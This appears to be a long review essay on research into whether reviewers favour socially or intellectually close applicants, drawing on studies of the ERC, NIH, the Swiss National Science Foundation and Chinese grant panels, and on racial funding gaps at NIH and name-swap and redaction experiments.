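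Fisman, Paravisini and Vig (2017), in *Cultural Proximity and Loan Outcomes*, studied lending at an Indian bank that rotated its officers. As VoxDev's *Does your cultural background affect your credit profile?* explains, if Hindus were just better borrowers, their access to credit wouldn't change when a Muslim manager replaced a Hindu one. Under an officer who shared their religion or caste, borrowers received more credit and repaid more reliably, and loan sizes varied more. Favouritism could explain the extra credit, but better information fits the higher repayment and the wider range of loan sizes. Borrowers also kept repaying better after the officer left, so being watched by someone they knew wasn't the only reason they repaid.

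Garfinkel and colleagues looked at whether a venture capital firm invests more or less in startups from a partner's university after that partner joins or leaves. They compared this with the firm's investment in startups from other universities, and with similar firms that had no such change. The comparison fails if the partner left because the university had stopped producing good startups. They therefore checked that the firms had been investing in similar ways beforehand, and looked separately at partners who had died, retired or left the industry. They also examined deals where the partner from the startup's university left after investing. If those companies do just as well without the partner, it is more likely that the partner picked good companies than that the partner helped them succeed.

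### Swapping or hiding names

Researchers can also send judges identical applications under different names. Any difference in response beyond chance must then come from the name. This method can measure the effect of gender or ethnicity, but not the effect of knowing someone, because an invented applicant has no former supervisor or friends on the committee. A judge may also use the name to guess at things the application leaves out, so a difference in response doesn't prove favouritism.

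A less obvious problem arises when the qualities a CV leaves out vary more in one group than in the other. If the CVs are weak, applicants will meet an employer's standard only if they are much better than their CVs suggest. That is more likely in the more variable group, so employers will prefer it. If the CVs are strong, applicants will fall short only if they are much worse than their CVs suggest, so employers will prefer the less variable group. An employer who applies the same standard to both groups can therefore seem to favour either one, depending on how strong the researchers made the CVs. Bramoullé and Huremović trace this criticism to James Heckman and Peter Siegelman. They add that when David Neumark allowed for this problem in a well-known study of Black and white job applicants, he found stronger evidence of discrimination than the original study had.

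Hiding applicants' names removes both favouritism and information. If applicants with ties to a judge win less often without their names, the judge may have been favouring them before, or she may now lack useful knowledge about them. To find out which, a researcher has to compare how projects turn out when judges chose them with and without names. Judges may still recognise an applicant from the topic or, as at ICLR, from a paper already online, and the comparison will then understate how much ties matter.

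## Do grant reviewers favour applicants close to them, and do they judge them better?

The European Research Council (ERC), Europe's leading source of competitive funding for basic research, awarded over €2.1 billion to 1,103 projects in 2024. Its reviewers and applicants come from many countries, so a proposal often goes to one reviewer who shares the applicant's nationality and several who don't. Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub compared these reviewers' assessments of the same proposal, using all 37,073 applications from 2019 to 2023.

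The ERC decides in two steps. In the first, about four members of a 15-person panel read a short version of the proposal. Each scores the project and the applicant separately, from 1 to 5 (best). The panel then meets and lets about a third of the proposals through. In the second step, panel members read a longer version, consult outside experts and interview the applicant. About 14% of applicants win funding.

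### Shared gender and nationality

Reviewers gave higher scores to applicants who shared their gender, citizenship or country of work. In the first step, the average increases were:

| What reviewer and applicant share | Project score | Applicant score |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| Country of work only | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Citizenship only | 0.075 | 0.055 |
| Country of work and citizenship | 0.164 | 0.083 |

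The gender effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only 2–5% of a standard deviation, which is too small to change many decisions. It was largest in the life and physical sciences and close to zero in the social sciences and humanities.

Shared nationality matters more. A reviewer who shares both country and citizenship with the applicant adds 16% of a standard deviation to the project score. With four reviewers, one such reviewer raises the proposal's average by about 0.04 points. That could change the outcome for a proposal near the cutoff, but not for a bad one.

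The effects of country and citizenship probably don't arise because reviewers prefer topics and methods that are popular in their own country. Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub used a language model to compare each proposal with the reviewer's 20 most-cited papers. They also checked whether the reviewer and applicant had written papers together, or with the same third person, in the previous ten years, and whether the proposal's keywords included the most common one among the proposals that reviewer assessed. Accounting for these factors didn't change the effects.

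The spread of scores is also evidence against better information as the main reason reviewers favour compatriots. Better information should produce extra low scores, but reviewers who shared both country and citizenship with the applicant gave the lowest project score slightly less often than usual. They gave the top score one percentage point more often, against a usual rate of 4.7%. Reviewers could still be both better informed about compatriots and more generous to them, because generosity would hide some of the extra low scores.

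The table gives another reason for doubt. What a reviewer knows about a compatriot is presumably mostly about the person, such as her reputation at home. Yet sharing both country and citizenship raised the project score about twice as much as the applicant's score. (A compatriot might also know whether the host university can support the project, which would affect the project score.)

Not every similarity had an effect. Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub labelled the ten institutions with the most grants in each field as elite, and found no sign that reviewers favoured applicants from institutions of the same rank as their own.

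Individual scores matter only if they affect the panel's decision, and the evidence for bias in those decisions is weaker. Each additional panel member who shared an applicant's country and citizenship was associated with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance of passing the first step and a 1.0-percentage-point higher chance of funding. In the second step alone, where panels have more information, the nationality links were smaller and could be due to chance. There was no reliable link for gender at either step.

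These panel results are only correlations. A panel that attracts strong Italian proposals, for example, may also have more Italian members. Most panel members don't score any given proposal, so one more compatriot on a panel of 15 would raise a proposal's average score by only about 0.01 points. That is probably too little to add 1.7 percentage points to its chances, so either compatriots also help during the panel's discussion or part of the correlation reflects better proposals.

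If the link is causal, it favours applicants in large countries. Applicants working in Germany, the UK, France, Italy or Spain have more compatriots on their panels than other applicants. Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub estimate that this gives them an advantage of 0.9 percentage points, about 6% of the average applicant's chance of funding.

### Reviewers who have cited the applicant

Reviewers learn little about an applicant's science from her nationality, but those who have cited her papers have probably read some of them. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, measured how much these citation ties mattered at NIH, using almost 100,000 applications and citations from the five years before each meeting.

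Li compares applicants cited by standing members with applicants cited by temporary ones. The comparison would be unfair if standing members tended to cite better scientists, but there is little sign that they do. Among applicants cited by exactly one reviewer, the work behind the application earned 11.4 citations on average if that reviewer was a standing member and 10.3 if the reviewer was temporary, a difference that could be due to chance.

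Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, report Li's published estimate that each additional standing member who had cited an applicant raised her chance of funding by 2.2%. This is a proportional increase, so a 20% chance would become about 20.4%. In the 2013 draft, Li estimated the increase at 3.1% and calculated that an applicant would need to improve her proposal by a quarter of a standard deviation to gain as much.

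A quarter of a standard deviation seems large mainly because quality had so little effect on funding. On the draft's figures, improving a proposal by a full standard deviation would raise an applicant's chance of funding from 20% to only about 22.5%. The work behind funded applications averaged 10.3 citations, compared with 8.7 for rejected ones. Either committees were poor at recognising good proposals, or citations are a poor measure of what they were looking for.

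The average effect of a tie is small, but it differs greatly between strong and weak applications. In the top quarter by quality, each additional standing member with a tie to the applicant raised the chance of a fundable score by a little under two percentage points. In the bottom quarter, ties had no clear effect, which suggests that favouritism offset the harm weak applicants suffered from reviewers understanding their work better.

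Li's estimate of how much better reviewers judge applicants with ties to them has changed between versions. In the 2013 draft, the correlation between quality and funding was over 50% higher for applicants with a tie to at least one standing member. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) cites a 2015 version in which the increase was 30%. The correlation was weak to begin with, so even reviewers with ties to applicants must have missed many good projects.

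Li then estimated that if committees lost both the knowledge and the favouritism that came with these ties, the average quality of funded projects would fall by about 3%, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017). The draft's estimate was 2–3%. The draft concluded that the benefits of expertise "tend to dominate" the costs of bias, while the published paper has "weakly dominate", meaning that the benefits are at least as large as the costs. So ties to reviewers probably helped NIH choose slightly better research.

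The benefit may not extend to newcomers. For scientists who had never led an NIH-funded project, Li's estimates were too imprecise to show whether ties mattered. Li suggests that a reviewer who cites a newcomer's paper may know the senior scientist who ran the laboratory where it was written, rather than the newcomer. If so, reviewers have the least private knowledge about the applicants with the shortest track records, whose proposals are also the hardest to judge in other ways.

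The 3% figure also leaves out people who never applied. Li told the American Economic Association that a student from a minority group or a rural institution might look at a "clubby" field and decide not to enter it. Losing such students could reduce quality by more than 3% in the long run, or by much less. We can't tell which from application records, because these students don't appear in them.

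### Why closer experts can be harsher

Unlike Li's reviewers, those in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) didn't know who the applicants were, or who else was reviewing the same proposals. For this experiment, the team worked with a US medical school that was inviting short proposals for research on endocrine-related disease. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers as reviewers, some from outside the field, and randomly gave each of them 15 of the 150 proposals.

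Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. Differences in closeness accounted for up to 1.1 points on a ten-point scale, which is large given that scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 after adjusting for each proposal's quality and each reviewer's generosity. The researchers assigned proposals at random, so the lower scores can't be explained simply by closer experts receiving worse proposals.

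Boudreau and colleagues conclude that closer reviewers gave lower scores because experts notice more in a proposal, especially more of its faults. Three other explanations fit the scores less well. If distant reviewers were only less certain, their scores would be less accurate but no higher on average. If reviewers wanted to promote their own field, the closest ones should have given higher scores. If they wanted to hold back rivals, the harshness should have appeared mainly among the very closest reviewers, but scores fell steadily as closeness increased.

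It is less clear whether the harsher reviewers were right. A ranking based only on the closest experts' scores would have moved the average proposal by more than 30 places out of 150. Boudreau and colleagues believe the experts' ranking was more meaningful, especially among the best proposals, but their design doesn't rely on knowing a proposal's true quality. They also found that reviewers marked down highly novel proposals. This could be prejudice against unfamiliar ideas, but the researchers couldn't rule out that such ideas are worse bets.

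Gallo and colleagues found the same harshness when reviewers could see applicants' names. They analysed 1,450 reviews of 725 applications to a biomedical funding programme. Reviewers rated their own expertise on each application, and those who rated themselves most expert gave scores 0.84 points worse on a five-point scale than those who rated themselves least expert. This evidence is weaker than an experiment would provide, because staff chose reviewers for their expertise, which left few real outsiders, and because people who think of themselves as experts may be tougher on everyone.

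Expertise made less difference to the scores given by senior reviewers and to those given to senior applicants. Gallo and colleagues suggest that reviewers may overlook weaknesses in a proposal when they know the applicant has done good work before. That could be a sensible use of information or a favour to an established colleague. Gallo and colleagues had no record of how the projects turned out, so they couldn't tell which.

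They also measured how often an application's two reviewers agreed that it deserved funding. Among the top-scoring 15% of applications, pairs of more expert reviewers agreed 33% of the time and less expert pairs 35%. If experts recognised excellent proposals much more accurately, they should agree about them more often. The similar rates therefore count against experts having a large information advantage, though the less expert pairs still knew the subject fairly well.

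These results seem to contradict Li's, but Gallo and colleagues point out that Boudreau and colleagues measured how close a reviewer was to a topic, while Li measured whether a reviewer had cited the applicant. A specialist can see that an experiment will be difficult, but one who has also read the applicant's earlier papers may know that she has managed something similar. Li also studied the committee's decision after discussion, while the other two studies used individual reviewers' scores. A specialist who gives low marks to every proposal in the field can still persuade the committee that one of them is the best.

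Harshness does no harm if all applicants have reviewers who are equally expert in their subjects, because it lowers every score by about the same amount. But if specialists review one proposal and generalists review a competing one, the first is at a disadvantage. A small funder with expertise in one subject could therefore be too hard on proposals in that subject and too easy on the rest, even if nobody has a personal stake.

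### Colleagues, co-authors and reviewers whom applicants choose

The best-known early evidence of favouritism in grant review comes from Wennerås and Wold's 1997 study of a Swedish competition for postdoctoral fellowships in medicine. As Teplitskiy and colleagues recount, reviewers gave applicants from their own institution a "friendship bonus" of 0.22 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Sandström and Hällsten later studied newer applicants to the same competition and found a bonus of 15%.

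Both studies were small. Hu and Huang (2022), in *Connections and Scientific Grants*, report that the first had 55 reviewers and the second had 280 applications, and they call the evidence from both descriptive rather than causal. An institution that supplies reviewers may also have better applicants, which could explain part of the bonus.

Teplitskiy and colleagues studied a much larger sample of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to the journal PLOS ONE. They measured how many steps separated each reviewer from an author in the co-author network. A co-author is one step away, and a co-author of a co-author is two. Reviewers scored manuscripts about 0.11 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 4, for each step closer they were to the author.

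Private information is unlikely to be the reason, because PLOS ONE asks reviewers only whether the science is valid, and a finished manuscript should contain everything they need to decide that. A grant reviewer, by contrast, has to guess whether the applicant will succeed.

Doing favours for friends doesn't explain the pattern well either, because reviewers two steps from the author gave better scores than reviewers further away, though neither group had much to gain. Teplitskiy and colleagues think the main reason is that scientists close in the network belong to the same "school of thought", with similar methods and assumptions. A reviewer who favours work from her own school may sincerely believe she is upholding scientific standards. Excluding the author's friends as reviewers wouldn't solve this problem, because strangers from the same school would also favour the work. The researchers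 couldn't tell whether close reviewers were too kind or distant ones too harsh.

This can be consistent with the medical school experiment, where reviewers closer in topic were harsher. Two scientists can study the same disease while disagreeing completely about how to study it. They would be close in topic but far apart in the co-author network, so both studies would predict a harsh review.

Applicants can also influence who judges them. *Gender and other potential biases in peer review* (Severin, Martins and colleagues, 2020) analysed 38,250 reviews at the Swiss National Science Foundation, which used to let applicants suggest reviewers. The suggested reviewers gave scores 0.53 points higher on a six-point scale than reviewers the foundation found on its own. After adjusting for field, the applicant's age and other characteristics, the gap was still 0.49 points, or about 40% of a standard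 deviation. That is more than twice the effect of sharing both country and citizenship at the ERC.

The foundation had already excluded recent co-authors and colleagues from the same institution. Severin and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap may exist because the checks missed some conflicts of interest, or because the suggested reviewers knew the field better and could see why the project mattered. The second explanation is less convincing given the studies in which reviewers with closer expertise were harsher. The foundation also thought bias more likely and stopped taking reviewer suggestions in 2016.

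The gap probably overstates the effect of an ordinary tie between reviewer and applicant, though, because applicants who can suggest a reviewer will choose someone who likes their work and avoid colleagues who know it well and think little of it. Applicants choose references the same way when a funder asks for them.

Reviewers based in Switzerland gave scores 0.47 points lower than reviewers abroad, after the same adjustments. At the ERC, sharing a country had the opposite effect. Severin and colleagues suggest that Swiss reviewers may have known more about local applicants or marked down their competitors. Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub also expect rivalry to matter more at national funders. However, the Swiss foundation funds research in Switzerland, so there were few foreign projects for comparison, and reviewers abroad may be more generous to everybody.

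Severin and colleagues also found some evidence of favouritism by gender. Male reviewers gave higher scores than female reviewers did to all applicants, but the gap was larger for male applicants. The effect was small, as at the ERC.

### Hometown ties and grant panels in China

The clearest signs that ties can lead to worse choices come from China. In *Social Ties and Favoritism in Chinese Science*, Fisman, Shi and colleagues studied elections to the Chinese Academies of Sciences and Engineering, whose fellowships are among the highest honours for Chinese scientists. Candidates who shared a hometown with a member of the selection committee were 39% more likely to be elected. Among those elected, the ones with a hometown tie were half as likely as the others to have a high-impact publication.

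If voters had held all candidates to the same high standard and had better information about those with hometown ties, the elected candidates with ties should have been stronger on average than the others elected. This result therefore points clearly towards favouritism. Publications may miss some achievements in engineering, but that would explain the gap only if candidates with hometown ties were especially likely to have them.

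The whole advantage arose when the committee met in person. Members who knew something useful about a candidate could presumably have used it earlier, so the timing fits lobbying or an exchange of favours better than it fits inside knowledge. The stakes were high, since a fellow's election was associated with an extra US$9.5 million a year in funding for the fellow's institution.

Hu and Huang studied grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, which receives more applications than any other funder in the world. Outside experts first review each application, and about 30% pass. A panel of 13 to 20 scientists then meets to make the final decision. The foundation chooses the panel only a few days before the meeting, months after the application deadline, so institutions can't respond to its membership by sending more or better proposals.

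When an institution had a member on a panel, it won about 4.5 more grants of the kind that panel was deciding. Institutions that ever had a panel member averaged 3.5 grants of a given kind per year, so the extra grants would more than double that total. The same institutions won only about 0.9 more grants than expected in the years before and after, and under 0.3 more when their member was deciding other kinds of grants in the same field.

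The timing is good evidence that panel membership matters, but the doubling is hard to believe. Panels approve about three quarters of the applications that reach them. If an institution's finalists normally succeed at that rate, approving all of them would raise its total by only a third. Unless these institutions' finalists usually do much worse than average, something besides the panel's favour must be adding to the estimate.

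Hu and Huang's results for individual scientists are more plausible. In their strictest comparison, scientists won about 11% more grants when someone they had worked with on an earlier grant was on the panel. The increase was 18% if the two had worked together on at least two grants and 8% if they had done so once.

Grant winners with a connection published as many papers as other winners, but 9% fewer as first author, and those papers received 15% fewer citations in total. Hu and Huang conclude that favouritism was probably the main reason for the connected scientists' success. The gap in publications existed both before and after the grants, so how the scientists used the money didn't cause it.

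Part of this gap may have a cause other than favouritism. Hu and Huang count scientists as connected if they have shared a grant with a panel member, and people who often join other people's projects may be first author less often. The hometown study avoids this problem because where someone was born has nothing to do with how they work.

Both studies describe exchanging favours as an important part of Chinese professional life, so the effects may be smaller elsewhere. But committees in other countries also meet in person and judge people they know, and the Swedish results suggest that favours aren't confined to China.

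### Why intellectual and social closeness have different effects

Reviewers can be close to an applicant intellectually, by working on similar questions or knowing the same research, or socially, by sharing an origin, nationality, employer or personal history. An intellectually close reviewer knows things that bear directly on whether a project will work, but her interests can also push the score up or down, because she may want her field to grow or may see the applicant as a rival. This helps explain why reviewers who were close in topic were harsher in two studies, while those who had cited the applicant were more favourable in Li's study.

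Sharing a nationality or hometown with an applicant gives a judge much less relevant knowledge than sharing a research area. It can still create sympathy, loyalty or an expectation that the favour will be returned, all of which usually help the applicant. At the ERC, the effect of nationality stayed the same after Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub controlled for similarity of research, so intellectual closeness doesn't explain it. A funder therefore can't use Li's finding to defend a preference for compatriots or fellow alumni.

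Former colleagues and collaborators are close in both ways. They may know better than anyone whether an applicant is careful and honest, but they also have the strongest reasons to help. In the Spanish promotion exams, when evaluators had these ties to candidates, favouritism outweighed the benefit of their better information. A co-author can therefore be the best source of facts about an applicant but a poor choice to decide on the grant.

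The studies disagree partly because the researchers could measure different things. Li and the two Chinese studies compared decisions with scientists' publications. The European, PLOS ONE and medical school studies had only scores, which can't show whose judgement was right. Most of the evidence that ties improve grant selection therefore comes from Li, who studied intellectual ties.

A reviewer may share an applicant's field, nationality and former employer, but little of this research shows how such ties combine. At the ERC, sharing both country and citizenship raised project scores by 0.164 points, compared with 0.131 for the two separate effects added together, though the difference may be due to chance. If ties do reinforce each other, studies of one tie at a time will understate how much reviewers favour applicants who are close to them in several ways.

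## Race and gender gaps in NIH awards

A reviewer learns even less about the science from sharing an applicant's race or gender than from sharing their nationality. NIH asks applicants for their race and gender but doesn't share the answers with reviewers, who can only guess from a name, a CV or personal acquaintance. Because NIH has this information for most applicants, researchers have been able to track gaps between groups across the stages of review and run two large experiments with real applications.

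### The Black-white gap since 2000

*Race, Ethnicity, and NIH Research Awards* (Ginther, Schaffer and colleagues, 2011) made the gap widely known. It found that Black scientists who applied for a new R01 between 2000 and 2006 were 13 percentage points less likely than white scientists to win one, and Asian scientists were 4 points less likely. Black scientists submitted only 1.4% of the applications, while Black people made up about 13% of the US population (Kaiser, 2011).

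Researchers have measured the gap several times since. *Topic choice contributes to the lower rate of NIH awards* (Hoppe, Litovitz and colleagues, 2019) covers 2011–2015, *NIH peer review* (Erosheva, Grant and colleagues, 2020) covers 2014–2016, and *Analyses of Demographic-Specific Funding Rates for Type 1 Research Project Grant* (Lauer and Roychowdhury, 2024) gives figures for fiscal year 2023.

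| Years | What the rate counts | White | Black | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | New R01 applications | 29.3% | 16.1% | 0.55 |
| 2011–2015 | All R01 applications | 17.7% | 10.7% | 0.60 |
| 2014–2016 | R01 applications | 18.5% | 10.2% | 0.55 |
| 2023 | Applicants for any new research project grant | 30.8% | 23.1% | 0.75 |

The gap between Black and white scientists' funding rates shrank from 13.2 percentage points in the first period to 8.3 in 2014–2016. But NIH was funding a smaller share of all applications by then, and an application from a Black scientist was still only 55% as likely to be funded as one from a white scientist.

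The 2023 figures look much better, partly because they count people instead of applications and include grants smaller than the R01. Some of the improvement seems real, though. On this same measure, Lauer and Roychowdhury found a narrower gap in 2023 than five or six years earlier, although it had grown since 2022. Black applicants in 2023 were more often early in their careers and had won half as many previous grants on average. Adjusting for these and other differences removed about a third of the gap.

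In 2023, the funding rates for Asian and Hispanic scientists were 28.6% and 28.4%, and Lauer and Roychowdhury conclude that the gaps for both groups have largely disappeared. This is less clear for Asian scientists, who submitted more applications each than white scientists (1.8 against 1.6) and so had more chances to win at least once. After adjustment for this and other differences, an Asian scientist's odds of winning a grant were about 14% lower than a white scientist's, a larger gap than before the adjustment.

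When funding rates fall for everyone, the number of funded Black scientists and the percentage-point gap between Black and white scientists can both shrink without any change in their relative chances of funding. NIH funded fewer investigators in fiscal year 2025, when its success rate for R01-equivalent applications dropped by about 30%. If every group's 2023 funding rate fell by the same 30%, the number of funded Black scientists would drop from 296 to about 207, and the gap would narrow from 7.7 to 5.4 percentage points. But a Black scientist's chance of funding would still be 75% of a white scientist's.

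The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most fields outside medicine, had a racial gap in awards too. *Systemic racial disparities in funding rates at the National Science Foundation* reports that white scientists' proposals to NSF succeeded 1.7 to 1.8 times as often as Black scientists' in 2013 and 2014. NIH's ratio was about the same in those years. The two agencies review proposals differently, so something peculiar to NIH's procedure is unlikely to be the main cause.

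### Where the gap opens

Hoppe and colleagues followed applications through six points where Black and white scientists might fare differently. Of every 1,000 applications from white scientists, committees discussed 574 and NIH funded 177. Of every 1,000 from Black scientists, committees discussed 440 and NIH funded 107. NIH therefore funded 31% of the discussed applications from white scientists and 24% of those from Black scientists.

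If committees had discussed the two groups' applications equally often, and the extra ones from Black scientists had done as well as the rest, about 140 would have won funding instead of 107. That would have closed almost half of the gap. But the extra applications would probably have done somewhat worse, because reviewers had liked them less.

The institutes' final decisions did not contribute to the racial gap in funding. Institutes had the most room for judgement on applications ranked between the 15th and 24th percentiles, and they funded 25.2% of those from Black scientists and 26.6% of those from white scientists, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Black scientists were less likely to revise and resubmit a rejected proposal (36.8% against 43.3%), but only because their first attempts had scored worse, since both groups resubmitted about equally often when their scores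 were similar. Black scientists also submitted fewer applications each, but differences in career stage, institution and similar factors could explain this.

That left the choice of topic, the selection of applications for discussion, and the scores after discussion. After Hoppe and colleagues adjusted for applicants' records and institutions, selection for discussion contributed most to the gap. White scientists' applications had a 54% chance of being discussed, 8.2 percentage points higher than Black scientists' applications. Since this selection depends mostly on three reviewers' preliminary scores, the main question is why reviewers gave Black scientists' applications worse scores.

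### Publication records

Black applicants may have had weaker records when they applied. Ginther, Basner and colleagues tested this in *Publications as predictors of racial and ethnic differences in NIH research awards* (2018), using the short CVs that accompany NIH applications. They took 2,397 applications from 2003–2006, about 600 from each of four racial and ethnic groups, and entered everything on the CVs by hand.

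After adjustment for age, gender and foreign training, Black applicants were 13.4 percentage points less likely than white applicants to win an R01. Also adjusting for the universities where they trained and the fellowships they had held barely changed this gap. Adding their publications, weighted by journal prestige, cut it to 9.5 points, and adding citations to those publications cut it to 8.1. With all the other measures included, 6.9 points remained, so the measures together explained about half of the gap, mostly through publications.

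The 2011 study had also adjusted for publications, but found that they explained little. It used a computer program to match papers to applicants by name, which missed many papers. The hand-entered CVs listed 22.5 papers per applicant, compared with 17.6 from the program. The new measure of journal prestige also predicted awards better than citations did, perhaps because reviewers can see a journal's name on a CV but not the paper's citation count.

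A weaker record can result from unequal treatment. Black and white scientists published equal numbers of papers during their PhDs and first research posts, but the Black scientists' papers received less than half as many citations. Ginther and colleagues suggest that Black scientists got less advice from mentors on what to study and where to publish. A gap in publications then grew as careers went on, especially among scientists who did not win a grant. A reviewer who judges every applicant's publications by the same standard would carry these earlier disadvantages forward without adding any bias.

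Publications also explain little of the gap at the stage where most of it arises. In the years this study covers, NIH scored only applications that passed an initial screening. Even after controlling for every measure included, Black scientists were 12.3 percentage points less likely to receive a score. Among scored applications, the remaining racial gap in funding could have been due to chance.

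For scientists who had never led an NIH project, the model predicted that the gap would almost vanish if Black applicants had the publications of a typical R01 winner. This prediction compares Black applicants with an average winner's record to white applicants with an average applicant's record, so it doesn't show that publication records explain the whole gap. Taken at face value, it means that a Black scientist needed a better record to have the same chance. The estimates are too imprecise to be sure of this, and better ones would be hard to get because the sample already included nearly all the Black scientists who applied in those years.

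Hoppe and colleagues found that Black scientists who won their first grant had started with fewer highly influential papers than white winners, and that this gap narrowed once both groups had funding. The Black winners' earlier records therefore probably understated what they could do with the money, although the comparison includes only people whom NIH chose to fund.

### Research topics and institute budgets

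Hoppe and colleagues also used software to sort about 157,000 applications into 150 topics by the words in them. More than a third of Black scientists' applications fell into eight topics, which tended to involve health disparities, disease prevention and work with patients. Six of the eight had award rates below the NIH average. Across all topics, award rates ranged from 7.5% for one on ovaries and fertility to 28.7% for one on smell.

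Among applications that reached discussion, adjusting for topic narrowed the racial gap by 21%. The researchers suspected that reviewers preferred some topics for reasons unrelated to the topics' value. Their evidence was that grants in the topics with the lowest success rates had typically produced more influential papers than grants in the topics with the highest. If they were right, reviewers were showing homophily of interests by rewarding questions that they and their colleagues already cared about.

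Two years later, Lauer, Doyle and colleagues (2021) reanalyzed the same data in *Associations of topic-specific peer review outcomes and institute and center award rates* and reached a different conclusion. Michael Lauer had worked on both papers. NIH's institutes have separate budgets, and an application's topic largely determines which institute it goes to. The National Eye Institute funded 15.5% of first-time applications, while the institutes for child health and for minority health each funded 6.2%. Black scientists submitted nearly 15% of the applications to the minority health institute, compared with about 2% across NIH.

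Lauer and colleagues compared the 15 topics that accounted for half of Black scientists' applications with all the others. Committees discussed 47.2% of applications on these topics and 45.8% of the rest, and gave them about the same scores, but NIH funded 8.2% of applications on the 15 topics and 8.8% of the rest. Once they adjusted for each institute's award rate, an application's topic no longer made any difference to its chance of funding. The institutes responsible for the 15 topics had less money per application, and reviewers didn't seem to dislike the topics.

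This means the preference for certain topics lies with whoever sets the institutes' budgets rather than with the reviewers, but it leaves most of the racial gap unexplained. Adjusting for institutes' award rates reduced the estimated effect of the applicant's race by only 14%. Black scientists also did worse than white scientists who studied the same topics.

### Why the overall scores differ

Until January 2025, each NIH reviewer scored an application from 1 (best) to 9 (worst) on five criteria: significance, investigators, innovation, approach and environment. The reviewer then gave it an overall impact score, weighing the criteria as they saw fit. A biased reviewer could have used this freedom to give more weight to the criteria on which a Black applicant scored poorly.

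Erosheva and colleagues studied NIH applications from 2014–2016. They matched 890 applications from Black scientists with 1,676 from white scientists of the same gender, ethnicity (Hispanic or not), career stage and degree type, in the same area of science and at institutions with similar amounts of NIH funding. They also matched new proposals with new ones and resubmissions with resubmissions. The matching cut the gap in award rates from 8.6 to 3.8 percentage points. But career stage and institution may reflect earlier disadvantages, so the remaining gap could understate the total effect of race on a scientist's chances of winning an award.

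The overall scores of the matched applications still differed by 0.47 points, or 0.35 after further adjustment. The researchers calculated that a difference of 0.3 can move an application from the 15th percentile to the 20th, which is often enough to lose the grant. When they compared applications with the same scores on the five criteria, the gap fell to about 0.01 points. Reviewers weighed the criteria in almost the same way for both groups, so the gap must already be present in the scores for individual criteria. The gap was largest for approach, which covers the proposed methods and counts most towards the overall score.

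This result is limited evidence because the same reviewers gave both kinds of score. A reviewer who thinks less of a proposal because of who wrote it can lower the scores for approach and significance by as much as the overall score. Those scores will also be lower if the methods are worse.

Prakash and colleagues used a public sample of the same data to examine the next step, in which committees choose which proposals to discuss. Committees discussed 56.4% of white investigators' proposals and 43.9% of Black investigators'. The researchers estimated that this gap would fall from about 12 percentage points to 0.1 if Black investigators' proposals had the same distribution of preliminary overall scores as white investigators' in the same committees, and each committee still discussed the same number of proposals.

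Equalising the other measured factors, including career stage, degree, the institution's prestige, and whether the proposal was a resubmission, made little difference. This seems to conflict with the matching by Erosheva and colleagues, which cut the gap in awards by more than half. One reason may be that the public sample was designed to include many white scientists with backgrounds similar to the Black scientists', which already removed much of the difference in background.

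Committees decide what to discuss mainly from preliminary scores, so equal scores would, as expected, bring nearly equal rates of discussion. Committees could also discuss a proposal despite a poor score, and they may have done this mostly for white applicants, but the estimate makes it unlikely that this added much to the gap. The estimate assumes that nothing outside the data, such as an unrecorded aspect of a proposal's quality, affected both the scores and the decision to discuss.

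### Changing the name

*Little race or gender bias in an experiment of initial review* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) tested whether reviewers react to race itself by giving scientists the same proposals under different names. The researchers used 48 real R01 proposals. NIH had funded half of them on the first attempt and rejected the other half, which succeeded later after revision. The researchers replaced each applicant's name with one that suggested a white man, a white woman, a Black man or a Black woman, such as Greg, Anne, Jamal or Latoya.

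Each reviewer received $300 to score three proposals with NIH's own forms and instructions. Two of the three always had white men's names, so that reviewers wouldn't guess what the study was about. The analysis covered 412 reviewers, most of whom had reviewed for NIH before.

On average, a proposal scored no better under a white man's name than under the other names. This held for both strong and weaker proposals, and white male reviewers showed no more preference for white men than other reviewers did. The written comments used similar language for every group. Because other researchers might have analysed the data differently, the team tried 4,536 versions of the analysis. Of the resulting estimates of bias, 99.7% showed no statistically significant advantage for white or male applicants.

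The experiment by Forscher and colleagues showed that any bias was probably smaller than half a point, the threshold they had set for a bias that mattered in practice. But the entire racial gap that Erosheva and colleagues found between matched applications was slightly under half a point, so a bias too small for the experiment to rule out could still account for much of the real gap. However, the experiment's data showed no sign of such a bias.

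Hoppe and colleagues add that the experiment used only proposals that eventually won funding, from four NIH institutes, so it didn't cover the full range of topics. The reviewers also knew they were taking part in a study and may have been more careful than usual.

The experiment couldn't detect whether reviewers favored people they knew, which is its most important limit for a study of networks. To keep out anyone who knew the real applicant, the researchers gave reviewers a list of names, under the pretext of checking for conflicts of interest, and assigned them only proposals by people they said they didn't know.

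### Hiding the applicant

NIH ran its own experiment that hid applicants' identities instead of changing them. *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021) describes how a contractor removed names, institutions and other identifying details from 1,200 real R01 applications. Black scientists had written 400 of these, nearly 80% of all the R01 applications from Black scientists that NIH reviewed in 2014–2015. Another 400 came from white scientists with similar original scores, career stages, institutions and fields. The last 400 were chosen at random from white scientists' applications.

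Three new reviewers scored each application in its original form, and three others scored it with the applicant's identity hidden. The average scores, where 1 is best and 9 is worst, were:

| Applicants | Identity shown | Identity hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 4.13 | 4.17 |
| White, matched | 3.89 | 4.05 |
| White, random | 3.76 | 4.01 |

Hiding identities made almost no difference to Black scientists' scores but worsened white scientists' scores. This cut the gap between Black and white scientists by about half, whether the white scientists were matched to the Black scientists or chosen at random.

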